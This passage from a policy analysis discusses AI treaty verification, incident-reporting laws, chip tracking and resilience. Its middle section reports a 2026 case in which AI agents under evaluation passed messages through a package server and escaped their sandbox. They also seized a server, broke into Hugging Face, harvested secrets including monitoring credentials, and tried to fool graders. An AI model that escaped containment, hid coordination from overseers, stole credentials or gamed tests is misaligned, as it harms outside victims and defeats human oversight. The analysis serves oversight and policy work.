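This is nearly five times as high but still small. If the compromise blinds all six layers, the chance is 0.9 × 0.3⁶ + 0.1, or about 10%. Halving every layer's own error rate or adding a seventh layer with the same weakness would then make almost no difference.

Several technical layers could quite plausibly fail from the same cause. Network taps and power sensors may send their data to the same trusted cluster. If that cluster uses the same kind of chip as the host, a manufacturer's backdoor could falsify both the chips' own reports and the re-run meant to check them. The same make of seal or camera might also protect all the equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that the technical layers share many security problems and might share solutions. Sharing them would save money, but a flaw in a shared solution would affect every layer that uses it.

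The inspectorate's network could connect all six layers. It might hold sensor alarms, inspection plans, interview notes and the names of whistleblowers. An intruder who could read these records would know what to hide and whom to silence, and one who could edit them might delete a warning. National intelligence is the layer most likely to survive such a break-in, if each country keeps its findings on its own systems.

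The layers of monitoring that rely on people can also all weaken at once without any attack. They work because large AI projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom might reveal a violation. If AI systems take over most of the engineering, a secret project may need far fewer people.

Some connections between layers help the inspector. To defeat the chip features, a state might need engineers to find a flaw or technicians to tamper with servers, and any of them could reveal the plan. Baker and colleagues therefore expect the human layers to make the technical ones harder to defeat.

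The 0.07% figure also applies only where all six layers can work. Taps and sensors in declared buildings can't detect a hidden data centre. If only the three human layers could detect one, the chance of missing it would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, nearly 40 times the figure for all six. A host that understood this would build a hidden site. To find such sites, Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, or build servers that can't run without approval. Tracking chips would also require a definition of which ones count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out consumer graphics chips and says their potential for violations needs further research.

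### Monitors as a route for spies and saboteurs

A host may worry more about the monitoring equipment than about the other side's cheating. Taps between chips could leak model weights and training methods. Even a sensor that measures electric current can reveal sensitive information, because researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from a GPU's magnetic signals. If thousands of devices had a hidden off switch, a hostile state could use it to shut down much of a country's computing at once.

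Baker and colleagues propose safeguards much like those for nuclear inspection equipment, including simple designs that all parties share, random samples that the host takes apart, and escorts for inspectors. The host would also scan every device and limit what each one can send. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder for them to leak secrets and would prevent an outsider from sending a command to all of them at once.

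These guards suit some devices better than others. A coil around a power cable only takes measurements, so a saboteur could do very little with it. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway must carry all of the data centre's traffic, so customers lose access if it fails. The host would therefore want spare gateways, and the inspector would want to know that a sudden switch to a spare wasn't being used to hide something else.

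The safeguards also limit the inspector. A monitor without an internet connection can't raise an alarm remotely, so someone has to collect its data in person. If inspectors come once a month, a host could have several weeks to finish a secret run and move the model elsewhere.

### How ready the methods are

In 2025, Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually build all six layers, because they had found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expected that hosts could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure had advanced substantially. Precise monitoring might also require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. Only the human layers could offer some assurance with little preparation.

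The 2026 experiments made progress on measurement, but they don't show that the technical layers are ready. The sensor tests used single GPUs that the researchers controlled, and no state was trying to defeat the sensors.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology. They say most of the methods they examined need years of research, and they call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order". They expect that identifying a workload from its power use will be difficult when a state is trying to disguise it, though easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code. But they are hopeful about treaties, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately if governments allowed it.

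One of their more promising technical proposals is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves, while their link to the outside would be fast enough for text answers but too slow for joining a larger training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. At 40% utilisation, 128 of the chips in the earlier example could do about 1.6×10²⁴ operations in a year, less than a sixth of the EU threshold. That would be too little for a frontier training run but plenty for fine-tuning an existing model.

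## Incident reporting when breaches go unnoticed or unattributed

Incident reporting relies on developers to investigate their own incidents and tell the government what they find. This makes it much cheaper than treaty inspections, where inspectors look for violations that a state may be hiding. A government can use the reports to warn other potential victims and to judge whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. But developers can report an incident only after they notice it and connect it to their own model.

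### When the clock starts

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a foreign state has copied its best model therefore has no duty under this law to report the theft. If the stolen copy later helps to kill someone, the reporting period would begin only when the developer discovered the connection.

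New York sets a much shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a company from delaying its report by putting off a decision about whether an incident occurred. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines incidents as California does, so theft of weights doesn't count until someone is hurt.

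An earlier, broader version of the New York bill listed unauthorised access to model weights, and their escape, as incidents in themselves, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* adds that an incident also had to be evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, which the theft of a dangerous model presumably would be. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It brought key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

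The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Theft of model weights counts as such a breach under the code even if no harm has followed. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also counts cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

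China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover companies that run networks and don't single out AI developers. They have the shortest deadlines, but only for incidents above a set level of severity.

| Rules | Deadline | What starts the clock | Does theft of weights count by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | No, someone must be killed or injured |
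| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | No, someone must be killed or injured |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed starting point for general-purpose models | Doubtful, since the definition lists kinds of harm |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, within 5 days |
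| China's 2025 rules | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | The company discovers the incident | Only if it is severe enough, for example because the weights are officially "important data" |

A shorter reporting deadline helps less than it seems to if nobody notices the breach for a long time. If a breach goes unnoticed for 60 days, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 3 means the government hears of it after 63 days instead of 75.

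The argument for making every theft of model weights reportable is stronger than the argument against it, because the government needs to know about a theft to warn hospitals and power companies before someone uses the stolen model against them. A developer that is quietly watching an intruder may not want to put this in a government database that the intruder might be reading, but a confidential report to a small office could deal with most of this problem.

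### From incident to report

A regulator hears about an incident only if someone notices it, someone traces it to an AI system and its developer, the developer judges that it has to be reported, and the developer then reports it. If the chances of passing these stages are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, then N incidents produce

R = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

reports. With hypothetical rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%, 100 incidents produce

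100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 19

reports. Each rate looks fairly good alone, but the regulator hears about fewer than a fifth of the incidents.

If the number of incidents doubles while attackers become harder to notice, so that p₁ falls to 25%, the regulator still receives 19 reports and may conclude that nothing has changed. Conversely, if detection improves from 50% to 75% and the number of incidents stays the same, reports rise to 28 and the danger appears to have grown.

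Fines for failing to report mainly affect the last stage, reporting. Raising the reporting rate from 90% to 100% would add only two reports. Fines may even reduce detection, the first stage, because a company that looks less carefully for breaches has fewer to report.

The rates also depend on the attacker. If developers notice only 5% of intrusions by a skilled intelligence service, 100 such intrusions would lead to five detections and about two reports. The reports will therefore mostly describe careless attackers, and the most important thefts of model weights will be the least likely to appear in them.

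Data on ordinary intrusions suggest that 50% for the first stage isn't especially pessimistic. In the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2024, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days, according to its *M-Trends 2025* report. In 57% of cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from an outsider, including attackers demanding a ransom. When the outsider was someone other than the attacker, such as the police or a security company, the median was 26 days. These figures exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true delays are longer.

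### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented test of this chain. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave messages for each other and eventually to escape the environment.

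OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after the package server failed, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

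The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

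OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. On 19 July its monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Those attacks were unrelated to how the agents had got into Hugging Face, but while investigating them, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day.

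| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when the developer knew | When authorities and the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal server | 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff found the takeover on 5 July | OpenAI described the agents' message board publicly on 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI told the European Commission, then the public on 21 July |
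| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic knew by 30 July | Anthropic told the European Commission, then the public on 30 July |
| Medicare portal | June | The developer knew by September | The public heard in September |
| Google's case | May | Google knew by September | Google confirmed it in September |

The last three cases took months to become public. The dates don't show how much of the delay came from failing to notice the incidents and how much from deciding what to say about them, and a regulator would respond differently to each. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their models' attacks on real systems in the weeks after the Hugging Face case. Publicity about one incident may have led other companies to look for incidents of their own, or to admit to ones they already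 knew about.

In OpenAI's case the main failure came at the third stage. Two weeks before the break-in, staff noticed the agents' behaviour and traced it to the evaluation, but did not judge it serious enough to stop. More alarms alone would not have fixed that. OpenAI says its new monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. OpenAI also now requires staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes, which deals more directly with the mistake of 27 June.

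The alarm on 19 July also shows how little time staff may have to respond. It came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI did not report that the agents used these credentials to disable the tool, but an intruder who did so could escape detection entirely.

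OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May, but OpenAI did not become aware that its models were involved until 20 July. The EU code's five-day reporting period would have started only then, assuming the code covers an unreleased research model. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so it might have complied with every reporting law even though the announcement came eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet.

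California's law may not have applied. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below the billion dollars that would make the incident a catastrophe under the law. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and doesn't occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the automated graders in a test designed to provoke hacking but not deception, so a lawyer could argue either that the law applied or that it didn't.

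### Why agents are hard to trace

Investigators usually attribute an intrusion by comparing it with earlier ones. They look for familiar tools and servers, the attackers' working hours, and targets that would interest a particular government. AI agents weaken each of these clues. They can write new tools for each attack and work at any hour, and their targets may make no political sense. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers to their test.

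They also worked through other people's accounts and services, so an investigator who followed the traffic back one step would have found an innocent party. They used login details that Hugging Face's customers had accidentally published, stored files in a stranger's account on another platform, and sent traffic through a customer of a third company.

Even within OpenAI, it was hard to say which system was responsible. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that reviewed the case, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Two models took part, and the agents shared passwords and discoveries across separate tests. On 19 July, agents running a third model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package server. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for that server, which would have made it harder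 to tell their actions apart.

The Record reports that Hugging Face staff investigating the attack tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. A company without its own models or a special agreement with a developer may be delayed in the same way when it most needs to know who is attacking it.

An attack carried out with an AI model would be even harder to attribute if the attacker had used stolen weights. An investigator might recognise the model from its style, but thousands of lawful customers could be using the same one. The developer could search its records and truthfully report no sign of the attack, because the attacker's computers don't send records to the developer.

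### False attribution between states

In the Hugging Face case, the two companies were willing to compare evidence. OpenAI's server name and the stranger's account appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, and the stolen credentials matched. Two rival governments might refuse to compare evidence.

Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese platform on 11 July instead. Chinese investigators might have found the name of an American AI company's server within days. They could reasonably have suspected an American intelligence operation, since a government might well use a company's model or pretend to be that company. If China had responded by attacking an American network, an accident in a test would have started an exchange of deliberate attacks.

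In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel through which the two countries can discuss AI incidents. The channel would help in this situation because China could ask before retaliating. But if China had asked on 14 July, American officials would have had to ask OpenAI, which did not discover its role until 20 July. The United States might have denied involvement in good faith and had to reverse itself six days later, and China might by then have taken the denial for a lie. It would have been safer for American officials to say that they did not know yet and were preserving the records.

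A state could also abuse the channel by blaming a deliberate attack on an escaped agent. The other side could test this claim only by examining the developer's records, which a state that had planned the attack would have good reason to withhold or forge. A third party might also try to make the two countries blame each other. Attackers have framed other countries without AI. The makers of the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues pointing to North Korean hackers, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

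The two governments could agree in advance on what evidence to exchange. Each could send cryptographic fingerprints of the stolen credentials and tools it had found, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials. A match would show that both were investigating the same incident, but not whether anyone had ordered the attack. Neither government would have to reveal anything the other didn't already have.

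### Improving the reports

Better records would mainly help with tracing incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission believes evidence of an approaching incident is often scattered or overwritten before the developer learns of it. The Commission therefore considers it essential that developers record relevant information continuously. OpenAI was able to reconstruct its agents' actions to the minute, so records can work well even for a complicated attack.

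A useful duty would require developers to give each agent its own login, record every outside connection it makes, and send a copy of these records to a separate system that the agents can't reach. Developers already have most of this information, so the cost would probably be modest. But, like compute logs, these records would do little to expose a developer that wants to hide something.

Victims can report incidents that developers have missed or concealed. California and New York both let members of the public submit reports, although officials are required to review only those from developers. The victim also has to explain why the event qualifies as an AI incident, and Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI when it first announced the break-in. Governments would learn more by comparing AI reports with ordinary cyberattack reports, which victims can file without knowing that AI was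 involved.

Two separate sources would also let a regulator estimate how many incidents it is missing. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, victims report 25, and 5 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported 5 of the victims' 25 incidents, or a fifth. If they report the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, since

20 × 25 / 5 = 100.

Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method is accurate only if being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other. But developers and victims are both likely to notice noisy attacks and miss quiet ones, so the true number would probably be higher than the estimate.

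Reports of near misses could have helped most in OpenAI's case. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Its deadlines, however, apply only to serious incidents. The warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July would all have counted as near misses. An outside office that had received similar reports from other developers might have recognised the pattern.

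Companies will hesitate to report mistakes that the law doesn't require them to disclose. American aviation offers a model for encouraging such reports. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records requests, which protects a company from publicity but not from a fine. The European Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal thinks it isn't yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

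Protecting companies that report their own mistakes could reward careless ones. Limiting protection to unintentional mistakes that caused no harm outside the company would address much of this concern. The number of reports may be a bigger problem, because a company running millions of agents could have thousands of near misses a month. A regulator would have to restrict reports to a few types of incident, such as agents reaching the internet without permission or taking over a server.

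Independent investigators can examine decisions that a company would prefer not to discuss, but only if the company doesn't set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood produced a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded all three earlier warnings, the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. In its own report, OpenAI covers those events and admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Outside investigators without that date limit could have asked who made each decision and why.

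The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyber incidents, including the theft of Microsoft's signing key. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A replacement that investigates AI incidents would need the power to demand records and to choose the period it examines. It would also need strong security, because its files would detail exactly how agents had broken out of the leading companies' test environments.

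## Safeguards that work even if attackers usually win

If a determined state can get into any networked system, most of the reports, logs and signatures behind AI safeguards lose much of their value. Governments would then have to rely more on things an intruder can't change remotely, such as how many chips are in a building or what an engineer remembers. These checks still use computers to keep lists and process images, but people can usually repeat them after a break-in. An inspector who no longer trusts a chip registry can count the chips, while a developer whose weights have leaked has no similar remedy.

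### Chipmaking machines and factories

*How to Catch a GPU* describes how few companies can make the chips used to train frontier models, or the equipment and memory they require. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory.

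An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs regular parts and service from its maker, ASML. Spies who copy its design files over a network still have to build the machine. A government can therefore block sales and servicing even if intruders are reading all of ASML's email. This works only while nobody else can make such machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype, though it had not yet produced working chips. China also makes some AI chips with older machines, so a treaty would have to provide access to Chinese factories as well.

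*How to Catch a GPU* proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory if inspectors couldn't track its output.

A factory could evade a count of the chips it ships by declaring working chips defective and selling them secretly. Suppose it processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, with 60 large chips on each, and 70% of the chips work. If it told inspectors that only 65% worked, it could divert 30,000 chips a month. Inspectors could watch staff crush the rejects and compare the declared output with deliveries of memory. If each chip needs six stacks of memory, the diverted chips would need 180,000 stacks a month, which would have to come from another company, probably in another country.

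Factories keep these records on computers, where an intruder or the owner could alter them, but inspectors can keep their own tally on paper and recount sealed boxes. The count does not depend on any key inside the chip, so it would still work if hardware protections also failed. Inspectors would still have to rule out replicas, perhaps by disconnecting a sample of chips from the network and timing them on a difficult calculation.

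Counting new chips doesn't find those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the data centres for only 15% of all the chips, though it was looking only for large data centres.

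### Inspecting known data centres

Besides counting chips and installing cameras, inspectors could examine a data centre's design and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest this practice, which also comes from nuclear inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that inspection is easier if a few countries hold most of the chips, since fewer governments have to agree to it.

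Inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is computing can ask the host to switch it off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the last resort if other monitoring fails, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. Inspectors can then check in person that the main switch is open and the machines are cold, without attestation or network taps. Shutting down a data centre that also runs hospitals' software would be very disruptive, so governments would probably do it only if they already strongly suspected a violation.

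An inspection team could choose the site by drawing lots on the morning of the visit, to keep an intruder from warning the host in advance. The team would then need permission to enter any declared site at short notice.

### Satellite images and electricity

Inspectors also have to find undeclared data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, often an array of cooling towers. In the US, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array stands out.

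Smaller sites look more ordinary. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The figure of 10 MW comes from a single analysis, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the software did.

Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the treaty. The proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban training runs above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and 40% utilisation.

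| H100 chips | Appearance from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A shipping container | 289 days | About 790 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling-tower arrays | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large plant | 7 hours | 289 days |

A site too small for satellites to find would need more than eight years to exceed the loosest limit, but a container of chips could exceed the strictest in under ten months. Governments that depend on satellites therefore need a high limit, which becomes less useful as training methods improve. At the past rate of improvement, a run of 10²⁶ operations about 27 months from now would achieve what takes 10²⁷ today.

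These figures also assume that nobody is hiding the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. A state could build underground, or disguise a data centre as a factory that also uses a lot of power and gives off heat, such as an aluminium smelter.

The seabed is a less likely hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an underwater site with 100,000 H100s. Cables could supply the necessary 150 to 200 MW, and the sea would provide cooling. Maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about once every half hour, and many repairs involve unplugging or cleaning parts by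 hand. A state could install large numbers of spare connections, but this would be very expensive and take a long time.

Building the site would also attract attention. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building a large underwater capsule, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cable. Teague and colleagues think satellites would be unlikely to detect heat from the site once it is running, except in calm, shallow water. They think underground or disguised sites on land are a more likely way to evade a treaty.

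Electricity records could help find sites on land. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 MW day and night, and a 2023 study estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size. But millions of ordinary commercial customers each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips. The records also usually belong to a power company that the host state can pressure, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. Foreign governments may learn more from images of power lines and substations, which are harder to falsify than meter readings.

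Satellite images depend on computers too, since they pass through ground stations and analysis software. An intruder in an imaging agency's systems might delete a building from a picture. Comparing images from companies in several countries would make the deletion harder to hide, because the intruder would have to alter every company's images in the same way.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People inside a secret project may notice activity that satellites can't detect. A US bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects as a result. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May, a month after a House committee approved its own version. The bill would bar employers from punishing staff for reporting,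 and a credible report would trigger an investigation within 60 days.

The rewards could be large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over an alleged plan to smuggle chips to China through Thailand, involving an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. If the government collected a fine of that size, whoever reported the scheme could receive $17 million to $51 million. That might well be enough for a warehouse worker or an accountant at a reseller to risk reporting it.

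But the bill would collect reports through an online portal. If attackers can break into networked systems, a state that runs a smuggling ring could read the reports and find out who sent them. It could also send thousands of plausible false reports, so that investigators waste their 60 days on the wrong companies. Baker and colleagues suggest having employees meet regularly with inspectors in person, which would avoid the portal and make it harder for an employer to single out the person who spoke.

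Whistleblowing works better when many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A state would choose people it trusted and watch them closely, which could reduce both figures a lot. Rewards for whistleblowing also mean little to an engineer in a secret military laboratory who can't leave the country or safely spend the money.

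If AI systems did the engineering, fewer people would witness a violation. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of training such systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state that controlled the weights could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation. Some staff would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report it. An inspector could ask ten technicians separately which rooms they worked in last month and compare their answers. The method needs only paper, and to hide a violation, all ten would have to keep their answers consistent. The host could coach them if it learned the questions in advance, so inspectors should write the questions shortly before the interviews and keep them off any network. Inspectors would also have to stay within an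 agreed subject, or the host could reasonably object that the interviews were a way to collect its trade secrets.

### National intelligence

Spying doesn't need the host's permission, and it is the only one of these methods that works better when networked systems are easy to break into. If China can read an American developer's email, the United States can presumably read many Chinese developers' email. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

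Human sources have been very useful to inspectors and also very misleading. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, which it had previously denied. A few years later, an Iraqi informant known as Curveball invented stories about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the United States cited in its case for the 2003 invasion.

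Intelligence services are also targets. Between 2010 and 2012, China broke up the CIA's network of informants there, killing or imprisoning more than a dozen people. American investigators disagreed about whether a traitor or a compromised communications system had exposed the network. Face-to-face meetings and paper messages avoid some of this risk, but they are slow and don't protect against a traitor.

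Other countries may not believe what an intelligence service tells them, because the service usually can't show its evidence without exposing the source. Intelligence may therefore work best for choosing which building to inspect. Inspectors from several countries can then look for themselves.

### Leaving the model untrained

Pausing training or limiting its scale slows AI development, and it also works as a security measure because attackers can't steal a model that was never trained. A developer could also refuse to train a dangerous model until it had a secure place to store it. The SL5 Task Force's target for its highest level of protection is 2028/2029, so this condition could delay some models by two years or more.

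Not training a dangerous model makes more sense the weaker one thinks security is. If a rival will steal the model within two months, the developer pays for the training run, gets a lead of only two months, and creates a danger it can't contain. With good security the lead could last much longer, so the developer would give up more by not training the model. A company would still lose revenue by holding back, and a rival with enough chips might train its own model.

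A pause needs verification because each country would otherwise fear that the others were cheating. A complete halt is much easier to check than a limit. If nobody may run AI chips in a building, inspectors only have to confirm that the power is off. If the host may run customer services but not large training runs, inspectors have to work out what the chips are doing, using methods that researchers have not yet tested against a hostile state.

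A halt also leaves existing models open to theft by outsiders. Research into better methods could continue through small experiments, so the same number of chips could produce a more dangerous model when the halt ended. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends studying whether restrictions on research could slow this progress. Such restrictions would be far harder to check, because the research could take place on a few machines or a whiteboard.

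A narrower safeguard is to leave a dangerous skill out of the model, so that a thief would have to retrain the model to add it. That could take little effort if the model had learned the skill and was only trained not to show it, and much more if the developer had kept the relevant material out of the training data.

### Liability and insurance

Liability laws make a company pay for harm it has caused. They don't depend on a system staying secure forever, because courts act after the harm. The prospect of paying is meant to persuade the company to spend more on security beforehand.

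A victim who sues usually has to prove what happened. Suppose a criminal uses a stolen model to shut down a hospital. The hospital would have to show that the attack used that model, that the thief got it from the developer, and that the developer had protected it poorly. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs, which the thief might have deleted. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, removes only the need to prove poor protection.

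The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They let a court presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to hand over relevant evidence, which gives a developer a good reason to store its logs where an intruder can't reach them. The rules may not help if the developer never put the stolen model on the market.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent very large harms, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose poor security creates a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But a company with $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It might decide against security measures that cost $2 billion, even though they would be worth it to everyone else.

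Insurance can help because an insurer may inspect a company's security and charge careless companies more. Governments could require developers to carry it, as the United States does with nuclear power plants. But insurers are wary of covering attacks by states. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, hit the drug company Merck. Several insurers refused to pay, citing their policies' exclusion of acts of war, but American courts sided with Merck. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has since required many cyber policies to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks.

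Liability therefore works best for criminal attacks, accidents and moderate harm. It gives a company little reason to defend against a leading intelligence service if a court would not expect any company to stop one. Victims could hardly collect damages from the foreign state either.

### Preparing for the capability to spread

Resilience means preparing society to withstand harmful uses of AI, on the assumption that many people will eventually be capable of them. The best-known case for it is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It argues that attempts to keep AI from spreading are hard to enforce and leave the world brittle, because everyone then depends on a few companies and on the restrictions never failing.

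Narayanan and Kapoor would place more of the defences where the harm occurs. A model asked to write a marketing email lacks the context to detect whether the email is for phishing, but an email provider can look for suspicious senders and links. Those protections work whether the attacker used a stolen model, an open one or no AI at all. They also want defenders to have wide access to AI, so they can find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

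The defences that depend least on computers may be old ones. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A hospital with paper forms and an offline copy of its records can keep working during an attack, though more slowly. Such preparations remain useful even if hardware protections also fail, as long as people practise using them.

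Recent RAND work treats resilience as part of national strategy. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life, and that a country's gains from AI will depend on what remains after subtracting the damage they cause. On this view, a country that recovers quickly can outperform one with better models. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

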